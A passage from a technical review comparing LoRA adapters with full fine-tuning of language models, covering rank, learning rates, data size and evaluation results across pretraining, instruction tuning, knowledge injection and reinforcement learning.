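| DeiT-Tiny | Parameters compared with dense | Gap to dense training |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 0.007 times | 0.400 lower |
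| Rank 192 | 1.33 times | 0.092 higher |
| Rank 384 | 2.67 times | 0.042 higher |
| Rank 576 | 4 times | 0.004 higher |
| Rank 768 | 5.33 times | 0.024 lower |

The rank-1 adapter did much better than dense training, probably because it was too small to memorize the wrong labels. The loss rose with rank as adapters became able to fit those labels, peaked at rank 64 and then fell slowly. At rank 192 the adapter had more parameters than dense training and could represent the same solutions, but it still did worse.

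Ma reduced the gap by tuning the learning rate separately for each method, but did not close it. At rank 128, just below the rank at which the two methods are equal in size, dense training still led by 0.06 nats when Ma repeated the comparison on ten new seeds. Results varied between models, and Swin-Tiny adapters beat dense training at ranks 1 and 384 when each method had its own learning rate.

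Ma also showed how the form of the product can create such a gap. When A is frozen at a rank high enough to represent every update, the adapter's steps differ from dense ones only by the factor AᵀA. Ma made A amplify some input directions up to five times as much as others, and the test loss rose by 0.065 nats. An optimizer that corrected for AᵀA almost eliminated the difference. In ordinary LoRA both matrices change, and Ma does not establish which property of the product causes the gap there.

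The evidence for language models is thinner. Ma ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B, using 5,000 news items to be sorted by topic, again with 20% of the labels wrong. Dense training was ahead of LoRA at all twelve ranks tested, including the rank of about 1,075 at which the parameter counts match, though the gap at rank 1 was only 0.06 nats. The test used three seeds and adapted only attention, where LoRA performs worst, and the task was classification, not text generation. It shows that extra parameters do not guarantee parity in a large language model, but not how large the gap would be with adapters on every layer and clean instruction data. Thinking Machines found almost no gap in that setting at high rank.

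### Which published gaps survive tuning

The encoder gap in prompt-safety classification was a tuning artefact. The same study reports a 2.7-point lead for full fine-tuning on a decoder, a model that generates its answer, but the researchers did not search for the best learning rates in that comparison. When they halved LoRA's learning rate, its score rose by 1.7 points. If full fine-tuning gained nothing from a similar adjustment, its lead would be about one point.

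The continued-pretraining results of Biderman and colleagues are harder to judge. Biderman and colleagues report an exhaustive search over learning rates, but on raw code they trained LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same rate, 10⁻⁵. For rank 16, with α = 2r = 32, the tenfold rule would have given 10⁻⁴. They also used the same rate for ranks 16 and 256, although under the square-root rule of Chen and colleagues rank 16 needs four times the rate of rank 256. Some of the low ranks' apparent disadvantage may therefore come from the learning rate rather than from limited capacity.

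This objection applies less to the gap at rank 256, where the larger α made the adapter initially learn as fast as one with α = 32 and 16 times the learning rate. On the mathematical web pages, LoRA used four times the learning rate of full fine-tuning and still finished about nine points behind at rank 256. A shortage of capacity would also produce a gap on datasets of this size, whatever the settings.

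In Biderman and colleagues' experiment with instruction tuning on mathematics, LoRA's main disadvantage was slower learning. They used batches of 768 examples, far above the 32 at which Thinking Machines saw LoRA catch up with full fine-tuning. The large batches may explain some of the delay, but nobody has repeated the experiment with smaller ones.

"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" reports a code-instruction gap at rank 64 that is the hardest to attribute to training dynamics. The experiments adapted every matrix, scaled α with the rank and used a high learning rate, but the adapter still trailed full fine-tuning. If batch size had caused the gap, rank 256 should have trailed too, but it matched full fine-tuning.

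## Continued pretraining on billions of tokens

Full fine-tuning most clearly outperforms adapters in continued pretraining. Most of the evidence comes from Biderman and colleagues, who trained one model with both methods on raw code and on mathematical text, and tested it after eight training lengths between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens.

### The code and mathematics runs

The model was Llama-2-7B. The programming data was 20 billion tokens of Python from permissively licensed GitHub repositories. The mathematics data was web pages with the formulas preserved. It has only 14.7 billion tokens, so the longest runs repeated some pages. It also contains a lot of ordinary English, so it resembles general pretraining text more than Python does.

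Each dataset had four training runs, one with full fine-tuning and three with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. The adapters covered all seven types of matrix, with α = 2r. Each step processed about 786,000 tokens, so 20 billion tokens took around 25,000 steps.

A model usually scores better once its learning rate has fallen to zero, so a snapshot from the middle of a long run would understate what a shorter run can achieve. Biderman and colleagues therefore went back to an earlier checkpoint for each shorter length and repeated the last fifth of training with a falling rate. They also searched over learning rates for each method, but published the searches only for instruction tuning.

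The programming test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The model wrote 50 solutions to each, and the score was the share that passed all the automatic checks. The mathematics test was GSM8K, with 1,319 school word problems that the model answered once each.

| Tokens of Python code | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 14.3% | 14.2% | 14.4% | 15.2% |
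| 1 billion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% |
| 4 billion | 15.4% | 15.7% | 15.9% | 21.8% |
| 8 billion | 15.9% | 17.6% | 20.8% | 25.8% |
| 16 billion | 16.2% | 19.4% | 21.1% | 25.5% |
| 20 billion | 16.2% | 19.6% | 22.4% | 26.3% |

| Tokens of mathematical web pages | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 16.2% | 16.3% | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| 1 billion | 16.1% | 15.0% | 14.0% | 16.5% |
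| 4 billion | 16.5% | 16.4% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| 8 billion | 15.6% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 23.8% |
| 16 billion | 15.2% | 17.9% | 20.3% | 28.3% |
| 20 billion | 15.8% | 16.3% | 20.2% | 29.3% |

### How much extra data LoRA needs

With 20 billion tokens of code, the rank-256 adapter scored 22.4%, about the same as full fine-tuning with 4 billion (21.8%). Interpolating between the measured points suggests that LoRA at rank 256 needed roughly four to five times as much data as full fine-tuning to reach its final score. The multiple was about seven at rank 64 and about 22 at rank 16, where the score stopped rising after 16 billion tokens. LoRA uses about a third less arithmetic per token, so at rank 256 it needed about three times as much compute as full fine-tuning.

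These multiples describe how much longer LoRA takes to reach a score that full fine-tuning passes early. Between 8 and 20 billion tokens, the rank-256 adapter gained about 1.2 percentage points per doubling of the data. If that rate continued, it would need roughly 180 billion tokens to match full fine-tuning's final 26.3%. This is a crude extrapolation from two noisy scores, but few developers have close to that much text in one domain.

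On mathematics, the rank-256 adapter peaked at 20.3% after 16 billion tokens. Full fine-tuning passed that score between 2 and 4 billion, so the adapter again needed about five times as many tokens. But between 8 and 20 billion tokens, the adapter gained less than one point while full fine-tuning gained more than five, so more data of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. Llama-2-7B scored 14.5% before this training. Full fine-tuning raised that score by almost 15 points, and the rank-256 adapter raised it by less than six. The rank-16 adapter ended slightly below its score at 0.25 billion tokens.

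Biderman and colleagues' description of the gap on code as growing with more data holds for rank 16 but not for rank 256. The rank-256 gap was widest at 4 billion tokens, at 5.9 points, and had narrowed to 3.9 points by 20 billion. Full fine-tuning gained only half a point after 8 billion tokens, which allowed the rank-256 adapter to narrow the gap. On mathematics, the gap kept widening until the end of training.

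The mathematics gap is also more certain statistically. The final gap on GSM8K is nine points, and each score has a standard error of about 1 point. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its scores have a standard error of up to about 3 points, nearly as large as the final gap between rank 256 and full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning was ahead on HumanEval at all eight training lengths, which is unlikely to be pure chance, but those models share most of their training, so the eight comparisons are not independent. In both domains, each condition had only one main training run.

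Biderman and colleagues recommend LoRA for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines argue that LoRA can match full fine-tuning elsewhere, but they accept that it does worse in settings that resemble pretraining, where the data exceed the adapter's capacity. They agree with the earlier result but don't provide a second measurement of it, because their supervised experiments used instruction and reasoning datasets.

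### The rank of a dense update

To find out why LoRA trailed, Biderman and colleagues examined how full fine-tuning on code had changed the model's weights. If the changes were close to low-rank, an adapter should have been able to reproduce them.

They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest. The strength of each piece is its singular value, σ. For a matrix with n pieces, the first r account for this share of its total variance:

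share = (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

No other matrix of rank r is closer to the original by this measure. The number of pieces needed to reach 90% is therefore the rank an adapter would need to copy the dense update to that accuracy.

For the query matrix in layer 26, which is 4096 by 4096, the required rank was more than 1,500. That is about 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, which is 16, and six times the largest adapter rank in the study. Across the model, the required rank was already 10 to 100 times that of usual adapters after 0.25 billion tokens, and it rose with more training. It was higher in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last ones.

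This fits the observed gap, since adapters of limited rank fell behind as the dense update's rank grew. The timing fits less well, because the dense update already had a high rank at 0.25 billion tokens, when full fine-tuning led the adapters by only about one point. Evidently, scores can be nearly equal even when the weight difference has a high rank.

Part of the explanation may be that many of the pieces do little for the task. Random noise also has a high rank, and Biderman and colleagues show that adding a small amount of it to a matrix produces a similar pattern of singular values. The optimizer they used, LionW, may also raise the rank. At each step, it moves every weight up or down by the same amount, apart from a small shrinkage term. Replacing a matrix's entries with their signs usually raises its rank, so even a gradient with a few dominant directions can produce a high-rank change.

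Biderman and colleagues caution that although full fine-tuning typically finds high-rank solutions, this doesn't rule out a low-rank solution that works as well. The rank needed to reconstruct a weight matrix may be higher than the rank needed to do the task. They examined only continued pretraining, and suggest that instruction tuning might produce lower-rank updates.

A more direct test would keep only the 256 largest singular components of the weight change from full fine-tuning and measure the resulting model's score. If the score held up, that would show that a good rank-256 update exists and that LoRA's training failed to find it. If the score fell sharply, the smaller components would matter, at least for the solution that full fine-tuning found. In that case, a developer could use a higher-rank adapter, or merge one adapter into the weights and train another, so that the total change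 can have a higher rank than either adapter.

### Fresh web text on newer models

Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, and later models have had much more pretraining. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) found no such gap on Gemma-3-1B, a newer model with 1 billion weights. LoRA at a sufficient rank matched full fine-tuning. They updated six models from the OLMo2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with educational web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its original training data ended. One set had 6 billion tokens of the best-rated pages, and a broader set had 40 billion. They then tested the models on questions drawn from daily news.

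The capacity estimate implies that no ordinary adapter on a model that small could store 6 billion tokens of text, so matching full fine-tuning here did not depend on storing the text. But this experiment differs from the code and mathematics runs in ways that make it easier for an adapter to match full fine-tuning.

The text was less new to the model because web crawls revisit many of the same pages. Only about 30% to 40% of the addresses in these collections had never appeared in an earlier crawl. Python code differs more from general web text and probably requires larger changes to the model. Performance also levelled off within the first third of training, or about 2 billion tokens for the smaller dataset. At 2 billion tokens, the rank-256 adapter in the Llama-2 experiments was only 2 points behind full fine-tuning on code and slightly ahead on mathematics. The large gaps appeared later,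 while full fine-tuning was still improving.

Full fine-tuning also produced less improvement to compare against, raising Gemma-3-1B's score on questions about events after the cutoff by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights each type of answer equally. When Öncel and colleagues retrained two of their other models, the scores varied by 0.012 and 0.015 between runs. Variation that large could obscure a LoRA deficit of a fifth of the gain. A deficit as large as the one on mathematics, where rank 256 achieved about 40% of full fine-tuning's gain, should still have been visible.

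Öncel and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning generally taught less to models that had already seen more tokens per parameter. OLMo2-7B gained 0.09 on the newer questions, while Llama-3.2-1B lost a little. Llama-3.1-8B did not fit the pattern, and the model families also differ in data and design. If the pattern is real, adapters could match full fine-tuning on some current models simply because neither method changes them much.

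Their results therefore show that low-rank updates can match full fine-tuning at billions of tokens, though a gap may remain for unfamiliar domains. Nobody appears to have repeated the code or mathematics experiment on a recent model of 7 billion weights or more, with a learning rate chosen separately for each method and rank.

### New languages and specialized domains

Developers use LoRA for large language-adaptation projects, sometimes with additions that make it less purely an adapter method. *Racka* (2026) describes continued pretraining of Qwen3-4B on text that included Hungarian. The project put rank-64 adapters on every linear layer and trained 0.52 billion parameters in total, equal to 12.5% of the base model's parameter count.

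Adapters of that rank account for only about 130 million parameters, given the dimensions of Qwen3-4B. Most of the rest is probably the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Training this table could plausibly help with a new language, because the model may have poor representations of word fragments that were rare in its pretraining data. The project used a separate, lower learning rate for the parameters outside the adapters.

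Biderman and colleagues regard this combination as a hybrid of LoRA and full fine-tuning and left it out of their study. A good result from it would not show that a low-rank update alone is enough. Storing a complete new embedding table also makes the adapter larger and therefore less convenient.

Direct comparisons across languages are smaller. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) examined how training on one task or language affects others, and compared rank-32 LoRA with full fine-tuning on a subset of its cases. The average difference was 0.04 percentage points, but the two methods agreed on whether a score rose or fell in only about 67% of cases, so many differences cancel out in the average. The full fine-tuning runs also reused the LoRA runs' optimization settings, which probably put full fine-tuning at a disadvantage.

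In speech recognition, *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports word error rates of 25.60% for full fine-tuning and 26.28% for the best LoRA run. The LoRA run made about 1.1 passes through 675 hours of audio, while full fine-tuning made two passes through 1,367 hours, or almost four times as much training audio. This could easily account for the 0.7-point difference. The paper concludes that the two methods reach comparable final quality when LoRA is properly configured, but that full fine-tuning needs less tuning and adapts more easily to additional data.

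### Teaching new facts

Developers often want to add only a few thousand facts or a set of documents, far less than billions of tokens. Adapters have enough capacity for this in principle. It is harder to train the model to use the information in answers without losing accuracy elsewhere.

Pletenev and colleagues generated 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of structured facts, and put each one to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several sets of worked examples in the prompt. The model never answered 14,373 of them correctly, so the researchers treated those facts as new to the model and drew their training facts from them. Adding ten rewordings of each question to the training data made their rank-1 adapter learn faster and raised its recall of 3,000 new facts from 98% to 99%.

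These scores measure recall of answers to questions the adapter was trained on. They do not test whether the model can combine a new fact with others or answer a question about it from another direction. Some of the facts may not have been new, because DBpedia draws on Wikipedia, which is normally in language models' pretraining data. Some of the training may therefore have made half-learned facts easier to retrieve.

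*Where Should a Document Live* (2026) objects that other work on knowledge injection, including Parametric RAG, tests adapters on text that was presumably already in the base model's training data. Parametric RAG trains a separate LoRA adapter for each document and merges the relevant ones when a question arrives. Its test documents were Wikipedia paragraphs, so good results could come from the base model's earlier training and overstate how well an adapter stores new information.

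In almost all of the settings that Pletenev and colleagues tried, the training also worsened more of the model's answers to the wider set of questions than it improved. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell as the number of new facts rose. The model also became less likely to decline to answer, and when certain entities were overrepresented in the training data, it tended to fall back on a few overrepresented answers. Mixing in facts the model had already learned, which had slowed the learning of new ones, reduced the damage.

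Several of these problems are not specific to LoRA. According to the review of earlier work in *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026), supervised fine-tuning in general teaches new facts more slowly than facts that agree with pretraining, and models hallucinate more as they learn the new facts. *KORE* (2025) compares LoRA and full fine-tuning more directly, on models that process both images and text. Both methods reached a very low training loss on a dataset of new knowledge but did poorly when tested on applying it.

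The form of the training data can greatly affect how much an adapter learns. Back and colleagues trained adapters on the contents of 15 recent machine-learning papers, then asked 450 questions that tested recall, comprehension and the logic of each paper's argument. Another language model graded the answers. The adapter on Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.19 when trained on the original text, the format used in continued pretraining. It scored 5.89 when trained on questions and answers that GPT-4.1 had written from the same papers, with only about one and a half times as many tokens. A mixture of the original text, summaries, rewritten passages and questions raised the score to 6.82. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 4.59 on the original text to 5.41 on questions and answers.

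Repeating a fact in varied forms probably helps because a model that sees it in only one passage learns only one way to retrieve it. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) also found that next-token training directly on a small set of documents had limited effect. It cites the known problem that a model trained this way on "A is B" may fail to infer "B is A". A developer with few documents is therefore likely to gain more from rewriting them as varied questions and summaries than from replacing a suitably sized adapter with full fine-tuning.

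## Instruction tuning and supervised reasoning data

The gap between adapters and full fine-tuning is much smaller in instruction tuning than in continued pretraining, and at high rank it often disappears. But the rank, the number of passes through the data and the test used can each change the result by several points, and the two main studies differed on all three.

### Code and mathematics instructions

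Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on instruction data under the same four conditions as their continued-pretraining runs. The code set contained programming questions and answers, and GPT-4 had rewritten the questions to make them harder. For each condition, they did separate runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 passes over the data.

After four passes over the instruction data, the rank-16 adapter solved 35.8% of the HumanEval problems, rank 64 solved 41.7%, rank 256 solved 49.8%, and full fine-tuning solved 47.0%. Full fine-tuning reached its best score, 49.7%, only after eight passes. Rank 256 matched that score in half the passes, so LoRA does not always learn more slowly from instruction data. HumanEval scores near 50% have a standard error of up to about 4 points, so rank 256's lead over full fine-tuning after four passes could easily be chance. The lower scores at lower ranks are less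 likely to be chance, because higher ranks scored higher from the first pass onward.

These scores used a sampling temperature of 0.2, which makes a model choose its most likely tokens almost every time. Biderman and colleagues also tested the four-pass models at a temperature of 0.8, which produces more varied answers. They sampled 256 solutions to each problem and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k solutions is correct. If c of n sampled solutions are correct, then:

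pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that gets 8 of its 256 solutions right has a 3% chance of success with one attempt and a 90% chance with 64. At high k, a model can therefore score well on a problem it solves only occasionally.

Full fine-tuning led rank 256 at every k below 64, including k = 1, where rank 256 had been ahead at the lower temperature. The study's main text describes the two as equal from k = 64 onward, but its appendix describes full fine-tuning as ahead throughout, so any difference at high k is probably small. Since the order at k = 1 changed with temperature, whether rank 256 matches full fine-tuning depends partly on how the model generates its answers. The order may have changed because full fine-tuning left the model with a narrower range of solutions, so the higher temperature caused it to make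 fewer errors than rank 256.

The mathematics set had 395,000 questions and answers, which GPT-3.5 helped generate from the training questions of GSM8K and one other benchmark. The table gives the scores on GSM8K's test questions.

| Passes through the mathematics set | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7% | 52.7% | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 58.8% | 60.7% | 64.1% |
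| 4 | 58.0% | 62.4% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 62.4% | 63.4% | 61.9% |
| 16 | 56.9% | 59.5% | 59.4% | 59.9% |

At its best, rank 256 achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's gain over the base model, which scored 14.5%. Rank 64 achieved 96% and rank 16 achieved 88%. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so only the rank-16 deficit is clearly larger than chance variation.

The comparison also depends on when training stops. After one pass, LoRA at rank 256 was 4.7 points behind full fine-tuning, but after eight passes it was 1.5 points ahead, because full fine-tuning had begun to overfit. A developer who can run only one or two passes on this dataset will get notably worse results with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

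Biderman and colleagues suggest that lower ranks did better here than on code because English mathematics problems are closer to the model's pretraining data. That may explain the results on these two instruction sets, but not the continued-pretraining runs, where the final gap at rank 256 was larger on mathematics than on code.

### General instruction data

Developers often train on broader collections than these, so Biderman and colleagues repeated the comparison on Tülu-v2-mix, about 326,000 examples that include conversations, science questions, worked reasoning and code. They tested the models after two, four and six passes through the data. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates the quality of 80 two-turn conversations. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The table gives the best of the three scores for each method.

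| Training on Tülu-v2-mix | MT-Bench (out of 10) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 | 6.00 | 50.4% | 28.0% |
| Rank 64 | 5.94 | 50.9% | 29.5% |
| Rank 256 | 5.89 | 50.2% | 33.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 5.86 | 50.7% | 32.4% |

A rank-16 adapter did as well as full fine-tuning on conversation and general knowledge. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, too few to detect a small difference, but the base model scored 2.74, so all four methods had clearly taught the model to hold a conversation. Rank seemed to matter in mathematics, where rank 16 finished about four points behind full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also peaked after two passes on both MMLU and GSM8K, while most of the adapters needed four or six.

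Earlier studies of instruction tuning reached mixed conclusions. Biderman and colleagues cite one in which QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen model at reduced precision, matched full fine-tuning on MMLU. In another, QLoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on the Tülu mixture for models of up to 70 billion weights. They also cite Astraios, a study of code models with up to 16 billion weights, in which rank-8 adapters did worse than full fine-tuning. Their results suggest that low rank and poor settings account for some of these deficits.

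### The rank sweep on Tulu3 and OpenThoughts3

Thinking Machines measured loss instead of test scores in its sweep of ranks 1 to 512. High-rank adapters tracked full fine-tuning, while lower ranks fell behind as the amount of data grew. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on Tulu3, the successor to the Tülu mixture, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a set of problems with worked reasoning. Loss varies less from run to run than a score on a few hundred questions, so it can reveal small differences between ranks. Each run made a single pass over the data, so a low loss could not come from memorizing repeated examples.

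The results were less consistent for the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, where high-rank LoRA had a lower loss than full fine-tuning on one dataset and a higher loss on the other. Thinking Machines suggests that this may be random variation between datasets, caused by differences in training dynamics or generalization. Differences of that size are therefore weak evidence of which method is better in general.

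The highest rank in the sweep, 512, is far above the usual range. A rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.7 billion parameters, so a rank-512 adapter has about 1.4 billion, about a sixth as many as the model. Results at the lower ranks are more useful to a developer who wants a small adapter.

Each curve also shows a slightly lower loss than a developer would usually get, because it takes the lowest loss across learning rates at each step and can switch between runs, while a developer has to choose a rate in advance. This applies to both methods, but a poor choice may hurt LoRA's results more in supervised training, because LoRA was sensitive to the learning rate in the experiments by Biderman and colleagues.

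### Why the two studies seem to disagree

"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" and "LoRA Without Regret" nearly agree on the final result of instruction tuning at rank 256. Their titles suggest opposite conclusions, but their claims mostly concern different ranks. Biderman and colleagues mainly criticize the low ranks that developers commonly use, and they recommend LoRA for instruction tuning, at rank 256 if memory allows. Thinking Machines claims parity with full fine-tuning only for adapters that cover all layers and have enough capacity for the data.

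The two studies still differ on how quickly LoRA matches full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found almost no gap during a single pass through the data, whereas LoRA at rank 256 was well behind full fine-tuning after one pass through Biderman and colleagues' mathematics set. The large batches in that experiment may explain part of the difference.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from comparing loss with test scores. The loss of an answer is the sum of the losses of its tokens, so small differences accumulate. If one model's average loss is higher by δ nats per token, its probability of producing a particular answer of T tokens is typically lower by this factor:

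e^(−δT)

With δ = 0.003 and T = 500, the factor is 0.22, so two models whose loss curves look identical on a chart can have quite different chances of reproducing a long reference answer. But most tasks accept many answers, and a model that gives less probability to the reference may give more to other correct ones. A small difference in loss can therefore accompany a large difference in test scores or none.

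*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by three researchers at Baseten, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on four customer datasets. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons. But in a related experiment, where a language model graded the outputs after the same number of training passes, LoRA was clearly ahead on a property-leasing task and about level with full fine-tuning on customer support.

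In the same experiment, the loss on held-out examples was lowest after about two passes and then rose, while the graded scores stayed level or improved up to eight passes. Stopping at the lowest loss could therefore select a different model than using the graded scores. The grading also has a weakness, because the researchers had refined the training examples until they passed the same kind of evaluation. Among models trained with the same method on the same data, lower loss generally went with higher graded scores, so loss is still useful for choosing settings within a method, though it is less reliable for choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

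### Replications and larger models

mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated part of the Thinking Machines work on Qwen3-4B, using 6,400 examples for the supervised runs. LoRA matched full fine-tuning, and its best learning rate was again around 10 times higher. The reproduction covers only small amounts of data, where even low-rank adapters may have enough capacity, so it does not test the claim that larger datasets separate the ranks.

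Baseten's *Practical LoRA Research* (2025) compares adapters with full fine-tuning as the dataset grows, on a single commercial task. Baseten trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes using 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 30,000 training examples, and five automatic graders each passed or failed every note. With 1,000 examples, full fine-tuning and adapters of rank 1 to 64 mostly scored about the same, between 1.7 and 1.8 out of 5. Scores rose steadily with more data, and ranks 1 and 4 fell behind only at 30,000 examples.

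Whether these results fit the capacity estimate depends on how many tokens per example count toward the loss. If the adapters covered every linear layer, rank 1 had about 2 million parameters and could store about 4 megabits at 2 bits per parameter. Rank 4 could store 17 megabits and rank 8 could store 33. Baseten puts the length of each note at about 1,000 tokens, and the final loss was close to 0.7 bits per token. If all those tokens count, the 30,000 examples contain around 22 megabits, which falls between the capacities of ranks 4 and 8, where the scores separated. But Baseten's calculation assumes that only about 200 tokens per example count. In that case the dataset contains around 4 megabits, and rank 4 should have had plenty of room.

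Baseten also found no sharp threshold in the training loss. With 25,000 examples, each doubling of the rank lowered the final loss on Qwen3-4B by about 0.009 nats. Clinical notes follow a template, and Baseten expects more varied material, such as mathematical proofs, to need higher ranks for the same amount of data. The test covered one task, and Baseten has a commercial interest in such results because it hosts customized models.

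The later Baseten study extends the comparison to larger models. Its main runs trained rank-64 adapters for one pass over 5,000 examples. The average loss gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning shrank from 0.008 nats on a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.003 on a 32-billion-parameter one. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token, LoRA achieved 97% to 100% of full fine-tuning's improvement.

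On an 80-billion-parameter model of the same type, the two methods finished within 0.003 nats of each other after the researchers corrected the learning rate for full fine-tuning. On a 235-billion-parameter one, they finished within 0.016 nats. The adapters were large in absolute terms. The one for the 80-billion-parameter model had about 8.9 billion parameters, more than the whole of Llama-2-7B.

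The study also varied the rank on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Compared with rank 64, rank 8 had a loss 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher, rank 32 was within 0.003, and rank 128 differed by less than 0.001. The loss plateaued at rank 64 with 5,000 examples, but Baseten's clinical-notes test suggests that higher ranks become more useful as datasets grow.

In some comparisons, LoRA beats full fine-tuning by more than an adapter's advantages could plausibly explain. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to choose software functions and fill in their arguments. With rank-32 LoRA, the model made exactly the right calls in 88.0%, 30.4% and 47.6% of cases on three datasets, compared with 80.4%, 22.8% and 44.1% with full fine-tuning. Laskar and colleagues conclude that LoRA better preserves abilities the model already had.

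But the untrained model had scored 28.1% and 45.3% on the second and third datasets, so full fine-tuning made it worse at the tasks it was learning. That looks more like an unsuitable learning rate or too much training than a general weakness of full fine-tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, choosing a learning rate for each method removed a gap that had favored full fine-tuning.

### Training on worked reasoning

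Supervised reasoning data demands more of an adapter than ordinary instruction data does. A single example can contain thousands of tokens, so a dataset with the same number of examples may contain far more information. Thinking Machines found that low-rank updates matched the loss of full fine-tuning on part of OpenThoughts3. This is encouraging, but one wrong step can spoil a long answer while hardly changing its average loss, so equal loss does not show that the two methods solve equally many hard problems.

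*SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to learn from reflections on their own attempts, cites a less favorable result from earlier work by Thinking Machines, in which LoRA lagged 13% behind full fine-tuning after large-scale supervised training. The figure is second-hand, and a rank too low for the dataset could produce a lag of that size. With SRPO's own method, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, which put it about 1.6 points below full fine-tuning's 73.3%. However, SRPO trains on the model's own answers, so this result does not show how LoRA would do on reasoning written by another model.

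*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compared how quickly Qwen3-0.6B learned with LoRA and with full fine-tuning on a curriculum of gradually longer reasoning chains, which the model had to carry out without writing down the steps. LoRA completed the same final stage as full fine-tuning, but needed 1.56 times as many training steps at rank 8 and 1.13 times as many at rank 64. Each LoRA step uses less arithmetic, so its total compute was 0.95 times that of full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 0.85 times at rank 64. These ratios are approximate because each condition had one run.

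In *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT*, Fireworks AI, which sells both kinds of training, taught Qwen3.5-9B to execute short programs in an invented language and write out every intermediate state. With the original settings, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 31 points on fully correct traces for eight-instruction programs. After Fireworks AI tuned the learning rates, LoRA got 475 of the 480 test traces right and full fine-tuning got 474. With 100,000 training programs, even a rank-1 adapter scored above 99%. The task probably requires much less capacity than varied mathematical reasoning, because it has fixed rules and a single correct trace for each program.

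Rank mattered more on another task, assigning values to a processor's storage locations so that no two values needed at the same time shared one. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 increased the share of valid answers by eight percentage points and closed most of the gap with full fine-tuning. Fireworks AI had not tuned the learning rate or broadened the data for this task, so part of the remaining gap may have another cause.

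The clearest remaining advantage for full fine-tuning appeared when one model had to learn three tasks with the training budget for one. Full fine-tuning initially led a rank-32 LoRA adapter by 11.25 points. A better learning rate for LoRA narrowed the gap by 5.6 points, and raising the rank to 128 narrowed it by another 1.4, leaving a lead of 4.3 points in a single run. When Fireworks AI tripled the budget to give each task its original amount of training, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning.

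## Reinforcement learning with small adapters

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rank-1 adapters have matched full fine-tuning on math problems, and an adapter with 13 trained parameters has achieved about two-thirds of full fine-tuning's gain. Supervised training needs much larger adapters. One explanation is that the rewards for a model's answers contain very little information. However, rank mattered in some reinforcement learning experiments, and in one study high-rank adapters learned almost nothing.

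### How much information a reward carries

The experiments here mostly use policy-gradient methods, which make an answer more or less likely depending on its reward. One widely used method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to each problem. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Many versions also divide this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 8 of 32 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25 before that division.

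In the simplest policy-gradient method, one answer contributes this much to the update:

G = S × Adv

Here Adv is the advantage, and S is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. S can have billions of entries, but it depends only on the model and the text it wrote. Information about which answers earn a reward can therefore enter the update only through Adv, which is a single number.

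Thinking Machines turns this into a bound using the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source:

I(G; R) ≤ H(Adv)

R is the unknown rule that assigns rewards. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another, counting here only what earlier training has not already revealed. H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a quantity. The update G is the product of S and Adv, so it cannot reveal more about R than the two do together. S adds nothing new about R, so any new information has to come from Adv, which carries at most H(Adv) bits. If the advantage can take B values, its entropy is at most log₂ B. This limit does not grow with the length of the answer or the size of the model, so each answer provides at most a constant number of bits, or O(1).

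When an answer is simply right or wrong, the constant is at most 1. Comparing answers within a group doesn't raise the total, because the 32 advantages all follow from 32 right-or-wrong marks. If the model succeeds with probability p, each mark contains this many bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

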